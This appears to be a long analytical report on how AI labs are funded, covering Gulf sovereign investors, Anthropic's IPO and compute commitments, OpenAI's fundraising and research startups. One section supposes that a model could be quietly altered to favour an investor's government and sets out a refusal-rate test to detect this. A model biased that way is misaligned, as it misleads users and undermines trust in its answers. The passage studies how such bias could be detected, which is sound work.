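Both governments can gain from the arrangement. The UAE gets an AI industry that may outlast its oil income. The United States gets money for its own data centres, and American companies get customers and sites with plentiful energy. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington research organisation, calls the Gulf "an external accelerator" for the United States. But the United States keeps much of the control, because the campus will continue to need new American chips to stay current.

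It's less clear how MGX's stakes in labs fit into this exchange. The UAE's commitment concerns data centres, so buying Aligned or financing OpenAI's US sites would serve it more directly than buying shares in Anthropic. Neither government has said which purchases count. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX's year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) describes MGX as building "intelligence hubs" in the UAE, the United States and Europe while backing leading AI companies. This suggests that MGX sees the two activities as parts of one strategy, but it doesn't show that a stake in a lab ever helped the UAE get a licence.

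Another MGX deal raised questions about influence in Washington. In 2025 MGX bought a minority stake in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance for $2 billion. It paid with a stablecoin (a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar) issued by World Liberty Financial, a company linked to President Trump's family. Sizzltek's *MGX Fund Management Limited* records that *The New York Times* called the announcement a vivid illustration of the ethical conflicts around the company. A stablecoin's issuer can invest the money it receives and keep the interest, so at a 4 percent return the deal could earn World Liberty about $80 million a year. World Liberty announced the payment about two weeks before the chip agreement, but no public evidence shows that the payment affected the agreement's terms.

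### Access to models

No public contract gives MGX, QIA, GIC or HUMAIN the right to use a new model early, though a government might reasonably expect this if its fund has paid billions of dollars towards the model. OpenAI said in 2025 that the UAE would be the first country to make ChatGPT available nationwide, but that meant wide use of a product that was already public.

Events in June 2026 showed that owning shares in an AI lab does little to protect a country's access to its models. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone, including users in the UAE, Qatar and Singapore, whose sovereign funds all owned shares in the company. International access to Fable returned on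 1 July, but the more specialised Mythos was still available only to approved US institutions and certain trusted partners, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

Shareholders couldn't have prevented this, because Anthropic had to obey the order. The episode is therefore weak evidence about whether a lab would do smaller favours for an investor when the law allowed it. But a government that mainly wants secure access to AI would get more from computers in its own country and an open-weight model than from shares, because a foreign company can't switch them off remotely.

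### Governments that back their own developers

Some governments would rather have a domestic developer than a small stake in a foreign one. The June withdrawal strengthened their case, and France's president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight. Britain, France and China have each put public money into their own companies, though the amounts and obstacles differ.

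#### Britain and Ineffable

The UK's Sovereign AI fund has invested in Ineffable Intelligence, David Silver's London startup. Britain has a particular reason to want a stake in such a company. DeepMind, Silver's former employer, also began in London, but Google bought it in 2014, so an American company now owns its most valuable products.

A small public investment can't prevent that from happening again. American venture firms led Ineffable's first round. The British government had set aside up to £500 million (about $670 million) for its whole Sovereign AI programme, enough to pay for about 79 megawatts of compute for one year at Epoch AI's cost figure. The investment may still help by showing other investors that the government supports the company. There is no public evidence that it gives Britain early access to Ineffable's models or a veto over a foreign takeover, although the government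 has separate legal powers to review takeovers on national security grounds.

#### France and Mistral

France has concentrated on compute. Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, is a partner in Campus AI, a planned venture with MGX and Bpifrance, France's public investment bank. Varghese reports that the campus could have up to three gigawatts of capacity and that Mistral would get priority access to it. This priority would cover computing rather than models, and neither state investor would receive it.

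Priority access to computing capacity may be worth more to a lab than the same amount of cash. Without it, Mistral would have to compete for capacity with much larger companies, and cloud companies have at times kept smaller developers waiting for chips. France gets a data centre and a stronger domestic lab, while MGX gets a European site and a share of any profits. Much depends on whether the partners build the data centre. At Epoch AI's figure, three gigawatts would cost about $114 billion.

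The campus would also leave France dependent on foreign suppliers, since Europe imports its AI chips. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI projects in which about 70 percent had at least one foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. They conclude that only the United States and China are on a credible path to developing frontier models independently. Domestic data centres can still give a government legal control over sensitive data and a place to run models if a foreign service stops.

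#### China's state funds and Hong Kong listings

Chinese labs can raise money from city governments, state funds, technology companies and the stock market. In March 2025 Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, announced investments from state-backed funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu totalling 1.8 billion yuan, or about $250 million. In return, local funds often want a company to open offices or create jobs in their city, and several cities are competing to become AI centres.

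AI labs now also raise money on the Hong Kong stock exchange, where Z.ai took in about $558 million in January 2026 and MiniMax about $619 million.

**Example: how long the listings paid for**

MiniMax spent $314 million in the first nine months of 2025, or about $35 million a month. At that rate, the proceeds from its listing would last almost 18 months. Z.ai spent $312 million in six months, so its proceeds would last less than 11 months. Both estimates ignore revenue, and both companies' costs have probably risen since then.

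These sums are small compared with the American labs' funding, but money may not be the main limit on Chinese labs. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China since October 2022. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the chip restrictions and had never been money.

DeepSeek raised about $22 billion in 2026, enough at US prices to buy racks containing more than 600,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. But US export controls keep it from simply ordering that many, so it has to rely on the chips they allow, Chinese alternatives and capacity rented abroad. As a result, another billion dollars buys DeepSeek less useful computing than it would buy an American lab.

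Money still matters, since DeepSeek wouldn't have sold shares to outsiders if its own funds had been enough. Chinese state funds can also help ease the chip limit by investing in domestic chipmakers, though new factories take years to produce results. For the next few years, US licensing decisions may have more effect than another funding round on what Chinese labs can train.

### The dispute over Gulf money

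Anthropic has taken money from states whose politics its leaders criticise, though it at first refused to. When the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its Anthropic shares in 2024, CNBC reported that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer on national security grounds. A company owned by Mubadala bought about $500 million of the shares, but the money went to FTX's creditors, not Anthropic.

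Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told employees in a Slack message that the company would seek investment from the UAE and Qatar, a change of policy. He admitted that this would probably enrich "dictators". The magazine WIRED obtained the message, which Oladimeji (2025), in *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*, dates to 20 July 2025. Amodei had previously argued that democracies needed to set the terms on which powerful AI entered the world.

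Dario Amodei's main reason for seeking Middle Eastern investment was the amount of money available. The Decoder's *Anthropic's CEO admits compromising with authoritarian regimes to secure AI funding* quotes his estimate that the region had "easily $100B or more" to invest, and his view that staying at the frontier would be substantially harder without it. He added that never letting a bad person benefit from Anthropic's success was "a pretty difficult principle to run a business on". According to The American Bazaar, he wanted a "narrowly scoped, purely financial investment".

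Amodei distinguished selling shares to a Gulf state from building large training clusters there, which he still opposed. A shareholder receives part of the profits, but a government with a frontier data centre on its territory has physical access to the machines and might be able to seize them or steal a model. According to WIRED, he also warned that an investor's implied promise to join future rounds could give it "soft power" and make its later requests harder to refuse.

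The criticism returned after Anthropic said in a May 2026 policy paper that democracies had to stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. In *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, an article for The Intercept, Biddle (2026) pointed out that the paper didn't mention Abu Dhabi's stake in the company. He called this a double standard, since Abu Dhabi is itself an authoritarian monarchy.

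The first reply, that a minority shareholder has no control, is convincing but doesn't answer Biddle's objection, which doesn't depend on control. MGX probably owns a few percent of Anthropic at most, and the founders' special share outvotes everyone else on general matters. But a company can be inconsistent in warning against authoritarian governments while making one of them richer, even if that government never asks for anything. Amodei's message had already conceded the point about enrichment, and MGX's reported gain has since shown how large that enrichment could be.

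Defenders also argue that refusing the money would only help rivals. MGX had already invested in OpenAI and would have kept investing in it and in xAI whatever Anthropic did. If Anthropic takes safety more seriously than its competitors, as it says it does, AI development could become less safe overall if Anthropic fell behind.

That argument was stronger in July 2025 than it is now. Anthropic's latest valuation was then $61.5 billion, and it had spent about twice its revenue on compute in the first half of the year. By November 2026, investors were ordering nearly seven times as many shares as it offered in its IPO, according to a Bloomberg report, so it could probably have replaced MGX's money without much difficulty. The earlier Gulf investments may have helped it reach that position, but so may those of each of the other large investors.

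The argument also applies equally to every lab. OpenAI could say refusing Gulf money would help Anthropic, and xAI could say it would help both rivals, so all three take the money and none gains much advantage. An agreement to refuse would avoid this, but labs have little reason to trust one another to keep it. Amodei seemed to recognise the problem when he told employees he wished Anthropic weren't in this position.

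The soft power he described depends on how badly a company needs its investors to invest again. Anthropic can now sell shares on the public market, so it has less need of a Gulf fund's money. OpenAI is more exposed because it was still seeking private money in December 2026 and had chosen MGX to co-lead its previous round. A research startup with a single large state investor would be even more exposed.

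### What would count as evidence of influence

No public evidence shows that a sovereign fund has changed how a frontier model behaves. But outsiders see few investment contracts and almost no private conversations, so the lack of evidence is only weak reassurance.

The strongest evidence would be a document. A contract could give a state early access, a version of a model with different rules, or a right to be consulted before release. An internal message could show staff changing a model's answers because an investor had complained. Testimony from employees would also count, especially if several independently described the same request.

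A change in a model's behaviour would be weaker evidence, because labs retrain their models for many reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the model became less critical only of the investor's government, soon after the investment, and in the main product as well as in a local version. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* notes that Anthropic has told Claude to favour answers that respect values such as freedom of thought. If Claude answered questions about censorship in China but avoided the same questions about the UAE, that would be hard to reconcile with Anthropic's instruction.

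**Example: testing for favouritism**

Suppose researchers test a model before and after a state invests in its developer. Each time, they ask 500 critical questions about that state and 500 similar questions about a neighbouring state that hasn't invested. Before the investment, the model refuses 4 percent of each set. A year later, it refuses 14 percent of the questions about the investor and 12 percent of those about its neighbour.

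Refusals about the investor rose by 10 percentage points and refusals about the neighbour rose by 8, so a general change in the model probably explains most of the increase. The remaining 2 points could easily be chance with samples of this size. If refusals about the neighbour had stayed at 4 percent, the result would deserve an investigation.

The researchers should ask their questions in both Arabic and English, since a model can treat the same subject differently in each. They should also test models from labs without Gulf investors, in case new training data or a news event has changed every model's answers. They need to save a model's answers before an investment closes, because labs retire old models and a later comparison may be impossible.

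An investor could influence a lab's decisions without leaving any trace in its models. The lab might choose a site in the investor's country, stay silent about that country's government or soften its position on chip exports. To tell whether the investor influenced such a decision, an outsider would need to know what the lab planned before the investor became involved and whether the decision also made commercial sense. Stargate UAE is hard to judge because OpenAI already had an Emirati investor when it agreed to the project, but it also clearly needed more compute.

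## How the need for revenue and new money steers the large labs

A lab's bills can change what it builds even if investors make no demands. Large labs sign compute commitments, which are contracts to buy or rent compute in future years whether or not they have the revenue to pay for it. Large commitments give a lab reason to favour models that will sell soon or help it raise more money from investors to cover its bills.

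### From a contract to a product

The cycle starts with scarce chips. Anthropic told investors that renting them for short periods "currently costs significantly more" than a multi-year deal (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). A lab that expects to grow therefore signs long contracts. Some of Anthropic's contracts last as long as 20 years (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*), and some require payment even if the chips go unused.

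Anthropic's customers have committed to spend much less than Anthropic has. Usage-based fees made up 79 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Kahn reports that in June its contracts guaranteed about $10.8 billion in future sales, or 1.2 percent of the $895.4 billion it has now committed to spend. Anthropic is trying to narrow the gap by offering discounts to customers who sign multiyear contracts with a minimum spend.

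The rest has to come from new sales or new investors. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it must "grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. If it succeeds, the extra customers need more compute, so the company signs more contracts to get it.

**Example: how much Anthropic has to earn**

About $447.5 billion of Anthropic's commitments fall due by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). Of that, $69.8 billion is due by September 2027, which leaves about $116 billion a year over the next three and a quarter years. If compute takes half of revenue, Anthropic will need about $232 billion a year in revenue during that period. Its annualized revenue was $68 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so it would have to grow by about 56 percent a year to reach that level by the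 middle of the period.

Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in the third quarter, so it may easily bring in the money it needs. But Williams (2026), in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong*, notes that demand for its products, including its coding agent, Claude Code, could be nearly saturated. Axios reported in June that some companies were already looking for cheaper models.

Anthropic doesn't face immediate pressure, because at the end of September, before it sold shares to the public, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. That was about twice what it owed for the next twelve months.

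### The two companies' accounts

Anthropic's figures below come from its filing. OpenAI doesn't publish accounts, so its figures come from press reports. The quarterly figures are from The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). The total for commitments is from a July report by The Information, as relayed by Deutscher.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
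|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | About $10 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times as much | Almost 3 times as much |
| Compared with the previous quarter | Up 47% | Not public |
| Operating result | Loss of $567 million | Not public |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Sales through partners | Counted in full | Only OpenAI's part counted |
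| Future commitments | $895.4 billion | More than $665 billion |

OpenAI lost more than a dollar for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic made about 15 cents. These adjusted results leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares, and the two companies may leave out different ones, but the gap is too large to be explained by definitions. OpenAI therefore depends much more on investors than Anthropic, which relies more on its customers.

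Anthropic's operating loss followed a second-quarter profit of $974 million. The company mainly blamed expensive short-term compute, but the loss also included a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

Anthropic's net loss looks far worse, at $104 billion for the first nine months, according to ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). About $94 billion of that is an accounting charge on its financing agreements, mainly convertible notes. When Anthropic's valuation rises, the value of what it owes the noteholders rises too, and it has to record the increase as a loss even though no cash leaves the company.

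#### Sales through partners

Both labs sell some of their models through cloud companies, which keep part of the price. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* predicted that regulators and investors would look closely at how Anthropic counts these sales.

**Example: one sale, two revenue figures**

If a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a lab's model and the cloud company keeps $25, the lab gets $75. The lab reports $100 of revenue and $25 of expenses if it counts the full sale, or $75 of revenue if it counts only its own share.

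Investors learned in October how much a lab's reported revenue can depend on how it counts sales through partners. Press reports had put OpenAI's annualised revenue, meaning its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, at $70 billion. Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that this figure counted partner sales in full, as Anthropic does, and that OpenAI's own share was about $50 billion. Counted the same way, the two companies had about the same annualised revenue at the end of September, although Anthropic's revenue for the quarter was 70 percent higher.

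Deutscher also gives OpenAI's annual growth as 77 percent, which can't be right if it refers to the $50 billion. OpenAI would then have had annualised revenue of about $28 billion in September 2025, more than twice the $13.07 billion it earned in all of 2025.

#### Commitments

Each company's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its latest rate. Anthropic has $213.8 billion in contracts that it can cancel or that start only if certain conditions are met, which leaves about $682 billion that is harder to get out of. Anthropic's total excludes the $150 billion to $175 billion it expects to pay under contracts without a fixed price. OpenAI has published no such breakdown.

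News reports give smaller totals for Anthropic, from $475 billion to about $800 billion. These totals come from its original October filing, and some leave out chip leases. The November figure also includes contracts Anthropic signed after September.

### Products that sell, and products that help research

Coding agents, which write, test and repair software, have been the large labs' most important new product. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, credits Anthropic's growth to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, an agent for office work. Anthropic gets about 80 percent of its revenue from businesses. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year, and estimated that existing customers spend at least 40 percent more each year. Such customers would be especially attractive to a lab with long compute contracts.

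OpenAI has moved in the same direction. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that growth had slowed in the first half of 2026 and then picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. He also credited the faster growth to the company's coding tools and ChatGPT Work, an office product.

But labs have a simpler reason to work on coding, because they write a lot of software themselves. They might make the same choice even if they didn't need the revenue. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* cites a report by the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code the company adds to its systems. A typical engineer there now ships about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though that doesn't mean eight times as much progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's core plan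 is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise.

Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025, when its quarterly revenue was $376 million and it spent $2.51 on compute for every dollar of revenue. It signed almost all of its current commitments later, so they can't explain why it chose coding. More likely, success in coding made the commitments possible.

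OpenAI made large spending commitments before its business sales grew rapidly. Its 2025 contracts with Microsoft and Amazon alone came to about 22 times its revenue that year. This timing fits the idea that the need to pay its bills pushed OpenAI towards business customers, but the company may also have been copying a rival's success.

Projects that either sell or help research, but don't do both, are better evidence.

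| Project | Likely to earn money soon | Useful for AI research | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents at both labs | Yes | Yes | Expanded |
| Office products at both labs | Yes | A little | Expanded |
| GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's security model | Yes | A little | Released in November 2026 |
| Advertising in ChatGPT | Yes | No | Delayed in December 2025, tested from early 2026 |
| Sora, OpenAI's video app | Less | Possibly | OpenAI announced its closure in March 2026 |
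| Anthropic's research compute | No | Yes | Grew faster than compute for customers |

The need for revenue explains the office products, the security model and the advertising better than research goals do. It also fits the end of Sora, since making video takes a lot of compute that OpenAI could use for business customers.

A lab under financial pressure doesn't always choose the quickest source of revenue. According to press reports of an internal memo, OpenAI's Sam Altman declared a "code red" in December 2025 because Google's Gemini was catching up. He told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and to postpone advertising, shopping and health agents, and an assistant called Pulse. OpenAI put off new advertising income to protect the quality of its main product, which it needed to keep its customers.

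### Research still gets most of the compute

Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on compute for serving customers in the first half of 2026, up 135 percent in a year. Its total compute spending nearly quadrupled over the same period, so the share spent on serving customers fell from about 44 percent to 27 percent. That share would probably have grown if Anthropic cared mainly about immediate sales.

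Kahn also reports that computing and infrastructure for research cost $9.7 billion in the same six months. That is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill of $8.945 billion, so the $9.7 billion probably includes other research costs.

**Example: an easy way to make a profit**

Anthropic's compute cost about $9.8 billion in the third quarter. If 73 percent of that still went to research and internal use, that share came to about $7.2 billion. Cutting the share by a fifth would have saved $1.4 billion and turned the operating loss of $567 million into a profit of nearly $900 million.

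Anthropic didn't make that cut just before it sold shares to the public, when a profit would have been especially welcome. It may have judged that investors cared more about its next model. Research compute also serves commercial aims, because it produces the models the company will sell next year.

Anthropic tells investors that it wants to keep raising its revenue per dollar of compute. Compute cost 48 cents for each dollar of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 58 cents in the third. A lab can improve this ratio by finding more customers, making its models cheaper to run or doing less research. It could also charge more, but competition makes that hard. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million.

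### OpenAI's smaller round

After postponing its IPO to 2027, OpenAI asked private investors for about $30 billion. It first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg, or $1.5 trillion, according to two investors quoted in Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026).

The talks lasted more than a month, during a bad period for AI companies. AI shares fell sharply in October, partly because of news that OpenAI's revenue was lower than people had thought. OpenAI reduced its fundraising target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and investors sent the first $11 billion on 6 November.

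SoftBank and MGX took part in OpenAI's new financing. *消息称 OpenAI 完成 110 亿美元首期新融资，估值 1.25 万亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, also names Coatue, T. Rowe Price, Sequoia, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz as investors. OpenAI was working with banks to sell more shares to wealthy people and small investors.

The new valuation was 47 percent above March's $852 billion, so investors still had confidence in OpenAI. But they wanted to buy less stock than OpenAI wanted to sell.

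**Example: how long $11 billion lasts**

OpenAI's adjusted operating loss was $10.9 billion in the third quarter, so $11 billion covers about three months at that rate. The full $20 billion would cover five and a half months, and the original $30 billion a little over eight.

OpenAI has money left from its $122 billion round in March, so it isn't about to run out. But the IPO's delay also postpones Amazon's conditional $35 billion. OpenAI will probably have to raise money again within a year or so, either privately or through the IPO, and strong sales to businesses would help it convince investors.

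It's hard to show that OpenAI has built any particular model to impress investors. It released GPT-6 Cyber the day before it received $11 billion from investors, but they had already agreed to pay, and the model has an obvious market.

### Anthropic goes public

Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and published the document on 26 October. Investors had talked about a valuation of $2 trillion, but by November some doubted even $1.5 trillion, and one shareholder suggested aiming for about $1 trillion.

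Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price its IPO at $83 a share on 18 November, above the range it had proposed. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) reports that this valued the company at about $1.5 trillion and raised more than $81.3 billion, the largest initial sum in any IPO. SpaceX had raised $75 billion in June.

The total later reached $93.5 billion. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gave the banks that ran the sale an option to buy additional shares at the IPO price. The final total is 15 percent above the first, the usual size of such an option, so the banks probably used all of it.

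Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November and rose, even though US share indexes reached seven-month lows that day, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

**Example: the cost of a low price**

At $83 each, $93.5 billion buys about 1.13 billion shares. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, and would have raised about $16 billion more at that price. At the second day's close of $88.91, they would have raised less than $7 billion more.

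Companies often accept a discount like this to make sure they sell every share. Anthropic could afford it because the $91.6 billion it received was more than all its commitments due in the next twelve months.

The listing also brings new duties. A company on a US exchange has to publish audited annual accounts and regular interim results, and it usually has four business days to report a major event. Shareholders can sue if it misleads them. OpenAI has no such duties while it remains private. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes how OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which showed an operating loss of $20.92 billion, became public only through a leak. A mistake like the one about OpenAI's $70 billion in revenue would be harder to keep repeating if the company published its figures.

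Publishing regular results could also make Anthropic more cautious about research that takes years to pay off, because a weak quarter will be public. Its founders' votes protect its managers from being replaced, but a lower share price would still make it more expensive to raise money and to pay staff in shares. Anthropic has been public for only two weeks, so there is no evidence yet that the listing has changed what it builds.

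### Labs with a rich parent

Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are funded by their parent companies' profits. If labs focused on coding mainly because they needed outside money, we would expect these two to have chosen a different focus.

For the most part they haven't. Parekh lists Google's Gemini and Meta's Muse among the models that followed Claude Code's success. This supports the simpler explanation that coding is useful to every lab, although Google and Meta also want customers and have to justify their spending to shareholders.

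The large labs differ mostly in what they do besides their main models. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and the Genie world models, neither of which had to pay for itself quickly. It also makes video models, which Google can use on YouTube, whereas OpenAI had to find customers for Sora on its own. Meta gave away the weights of its Llama models for years, which would be difficult for a lab that depends on selling access to its models.

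A parent company's profits therefore let a lab try more things, but only while the parent's managers remain interested. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its long-term research lab. The next month Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder, announced that he was leaving to start the company that became AMI Labs, and turned to outside investors to fund his work on world models.

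## What research startups build and where they end up

LeCun is one of several prominent researchers who have left a large company and persuaded investors to fund a different way of building AI. The table covers six startups whose progress the forecasting company FutureSearch has tried to predict.

| Startup | Founder | Money raised | Approach | Output by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
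| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, formerly of OpenAI | About $8 billion | Secret | None |
| Thinking Machines | Mira Murati, formerly of OpenAI | More than $2 billion | Open-weight models that customers can adapt | Tinker, a training service, and the Inkling models |
| Reflection AI | Misha Laskin, formerly of Google DeepMind | About $4.6 billion | Open-weight models | Beam 1.0 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, formerly of Google DeepMind | $1.1 billion | Agents that learn from experience | No product |
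| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta | $1.03 billion | World models | Research papers |
| Discovery Loop | Jeff Dean, formerly of Google | Hundreds of millions, by press reports | Automated research | No model of its own |

Two of the totals are uncertain. FutureSearch could firmly confirm only $2.13 billion of Reflection's money, and the rest of its total is based on data providers' estimates of a spring 2026 round. Safe Superintelligence's total includes an investment by Nvidia that press reports put at about $5 billion and NVIDIA (2026) called "substantial".

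### Safe Superintelligence: no product by design

Sutskever set out to avoid the cycle that keeps the large labs working toward their next product. He promised that his company would release nothing before it built a safe superintelligence, so it needs no sales staff and its roughly 50 employees can work on research alone. According to FutureSearch (2026), the company released no model, paper or demonstration in the 29 months to late November 2026.

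Some investors in Ilya Sutskever's company, SSI, may be getting impatient. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported estimates that they were pressing him to show progress towards a launch. Gavin Baker, whose fund Atreides owns part of SSI, said it would release a model in August, but none appeared.

Globes also reported rumours that the company had solved continual learning. Today's models stop changing when their training ends, so they can use a document a customer provides but don't retain its contents after the conversation. A continually learning model would update its weights during use, which is difficult because new information can overwrite older knowledge or safety training. The rumours came from unnamed experts and a researcher who had tried a model from a company he didn't name, so they are weak evidence of what Sutskever is building.

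Sutskever has no customers to please, but he still needs chips. Nvidia's investment came with early access to its next generation of systems, which the two companies said would increase Safe Superintelligence's compute tenfold. Nvidia has now supplied more than 60 percent of the money the startup has raised. Sutskever has also become less strict about releases. FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model?* cites a podcast interview in which he said even a direct route to superintelligence would involve releasing it gradually.

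### Thinking Machines: selling the means to train

Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer, has taken nearly the opposite course. Her company's first product, Tinker, lets customers fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own data. Customers write the training instructions on a laptop, and Tinker runs them on a large group of chips, dividing up the work and restarting jobs that fail. Teams without such a service have to build and maintain the systems for this themselves.

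Tinker keeps costs down by using LoRA, a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of extra weights used alongside it.

**Example: how much LoRA saves**

A model stores much of what it has learned in large grids of numbers. A grid of 8,000 by 8,000 has 64 million of them, and ordinary fine-tuning can change every one. LoRA instead trains two thin grids, one of 8,000 by 16 and one of 16 by 8,000, and adds their product to the original:

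adapted grid = original grid + (first thin grid × second thin grid)

The two thin grids contain 256,000 numbers, 0.4 percent as many as the original. Many customers can therefore share one copy of the large model and each keep only a small adapter.

In early results reported by Contrary Research, which belongs to a venture firm, a Stanford laboratory used Tinker to raise a model's accuracy on chemistry problems from 15 to 50 percent, and a Princeton team trained a model that solved 88.1 percent of a standard set of formal mathematics problems. Both are skilled research groups, so an ordinary company might gain less.

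In July 2026 the startup released Inkling, its first general-purpose model. It has 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active at a time, according to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026). Its mixture-of-experts design sends each piece of text through only about 4 percent of the model, which makes answers cheaper to produce. According to 董's *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*, a Chinese summary of a Financial Times report, the design drew on DeepSeek's V3, and the later stages of training used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Building on the work of these two Chinese labs therefore saved Thinking Machines some of the development costs that a leading lab pays.

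Fortune (2026) reported that Thinking Machines doesn't aim to profit directly from Inkling, its free model, and earns its revenue from Tinker, a training service whose customers include the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates. If people want to adapt Inkling, it should bring customers to Tinker. FutureSearch (2026) estimates the startup's annualised revenue at $150 million to $250 million, but the company has published no figure.

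### Reflection AI: open weights

Reflection also gives away its model weights. A customer can run an open-weight model on its own servers, keep sensitive data there and continue using the model if the developer goes out of business. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, and Fortune describes growing concern in the United States about businesses that use them to save money. A good American alternative could therefore attract governments and large companies even if it trailed the best closed models.

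Money alone doesn't seem to determine how good a startup's first models are. Investors valued Reflection at $8 billion in October 2025 and at $25 billion, before new investment, in March 2026, although it didn't release its first model of this kind, Beam 1.0, until October 2026. Thinking Machines has raised less than half as much as Reflection, but its best model, Inkling 2 Small, scores 31 on Artificial Analysis's index, one point more than Beam.

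### Ineffable Intelligence: learning from experience

Silver calls human data a fossil fuel, because people have written a limited amount for models to learn from. In reinforcement learning, Ineffable's trial-and-error method, the agent receives a score for each action in the simulator and adjusts itself to make high-scoring actions more likely. Silver's team at DeepMind used this method for AlphaZero, which was given the rules of chess and Go and learned by playing against itself, without human games to copy.

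The method worked so well in games partly because a computer can play millions of them quickly and the rules determine who won. Chemistry experiments are much harder to simulate accurately, and an agent may learn to exploit the simulator's mistakes instead of learning chemistry. For running a company or a hospital, there is no agreed way to score the results. Ineffable's prospects depend heavily on how many useful tasks it can make similarly easy to simulate and score.

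The company announced in June that it would use one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's next-generation chips on Google's cloud. The British government is one of its shareholders.

### AMI Labs: predicting the physical world

LeCun argues that large language models, which learn mainly from text, won't reach human-level intelligence. AMI Labs instead trains world models on video and physical interaction. Its method, JEPA, turns a scene into a short internal description and predicts only how that description will change. If a robot pushes a cup off a table, a JEPA model can ignore irrelevant details such as reflections, whereas a video generator has to produce every pixel of the fall. A robot could use JEPA's predictions to compare several actions before trying one.

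AMI has so far published theory but no model weights. FutureSearch's *Forecasting AMI Labs, Yann LeCun's Bet Against LLMs* reports that the medical software company Nabla has exclusive plans to build healthcare agents on AMI's models, and that LeCun hopes for industrial uses in 2027. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, describes world models as complementary to language models. This is a more modest claim than LeCun's, and if it is right, AMI could succeed even if language models continue to improve.

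### Discovery Loop: automating research

Dean, who was Google's chief scientist, launched Discovery Loop in August 2026 to automate scientific research. In automated research, a model proposes a hypothesis, designs a test, runs it or has a laboratory run it, and uses the result to choose the next test. FutureSearch expects the company to build this process mostly on other developers' models. Google's parent, Alphabet, is an investor and supplies the company's compute for the first year.

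Discovery Loop might train its own models later, since a system that automates research could also be used for AI research. But for now it looks as much like a customer of the large labs as a rival.

### Do startups fund what large labs neglect?

Investors often say that research startups explore directions that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have ignored. Radical Ventures makes a similar argument and sorts startups by the technical idea they pursue. The firm benefits if other investors believe this argument, because it owns shares in several of these startups and co-led Discovery Loop's first round.

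The table compares the main directions with work at larger developers.

| Direction | Startups | Work at larger developers |
|---|---|---|
| World models | AMI Labs, World Labs, Decart | Google DeepMind's Genie, Nvidia's Cosmos, Meta's V-JEPA |
| Learning from experience | Ineffable | AlphaZero at DeepMind; every large lab uses reinforcement learning |
| Automated research | Discovery Loop, Recursive, Inherent | OpenAI and Anthropic both say they are working on it |
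| Open weights | Reflection, Thinking Machines | Several Chinese labs; two OpenAI models in 2025 |
| Continual learning | Core Automation, Adaption Labs | Research, but the main released models have fixed weights |
| Text diffusion | Inception | An experimental Google DeepMind model in 2025 |
| Energy-based models | Logical Intelligence | Little public work |

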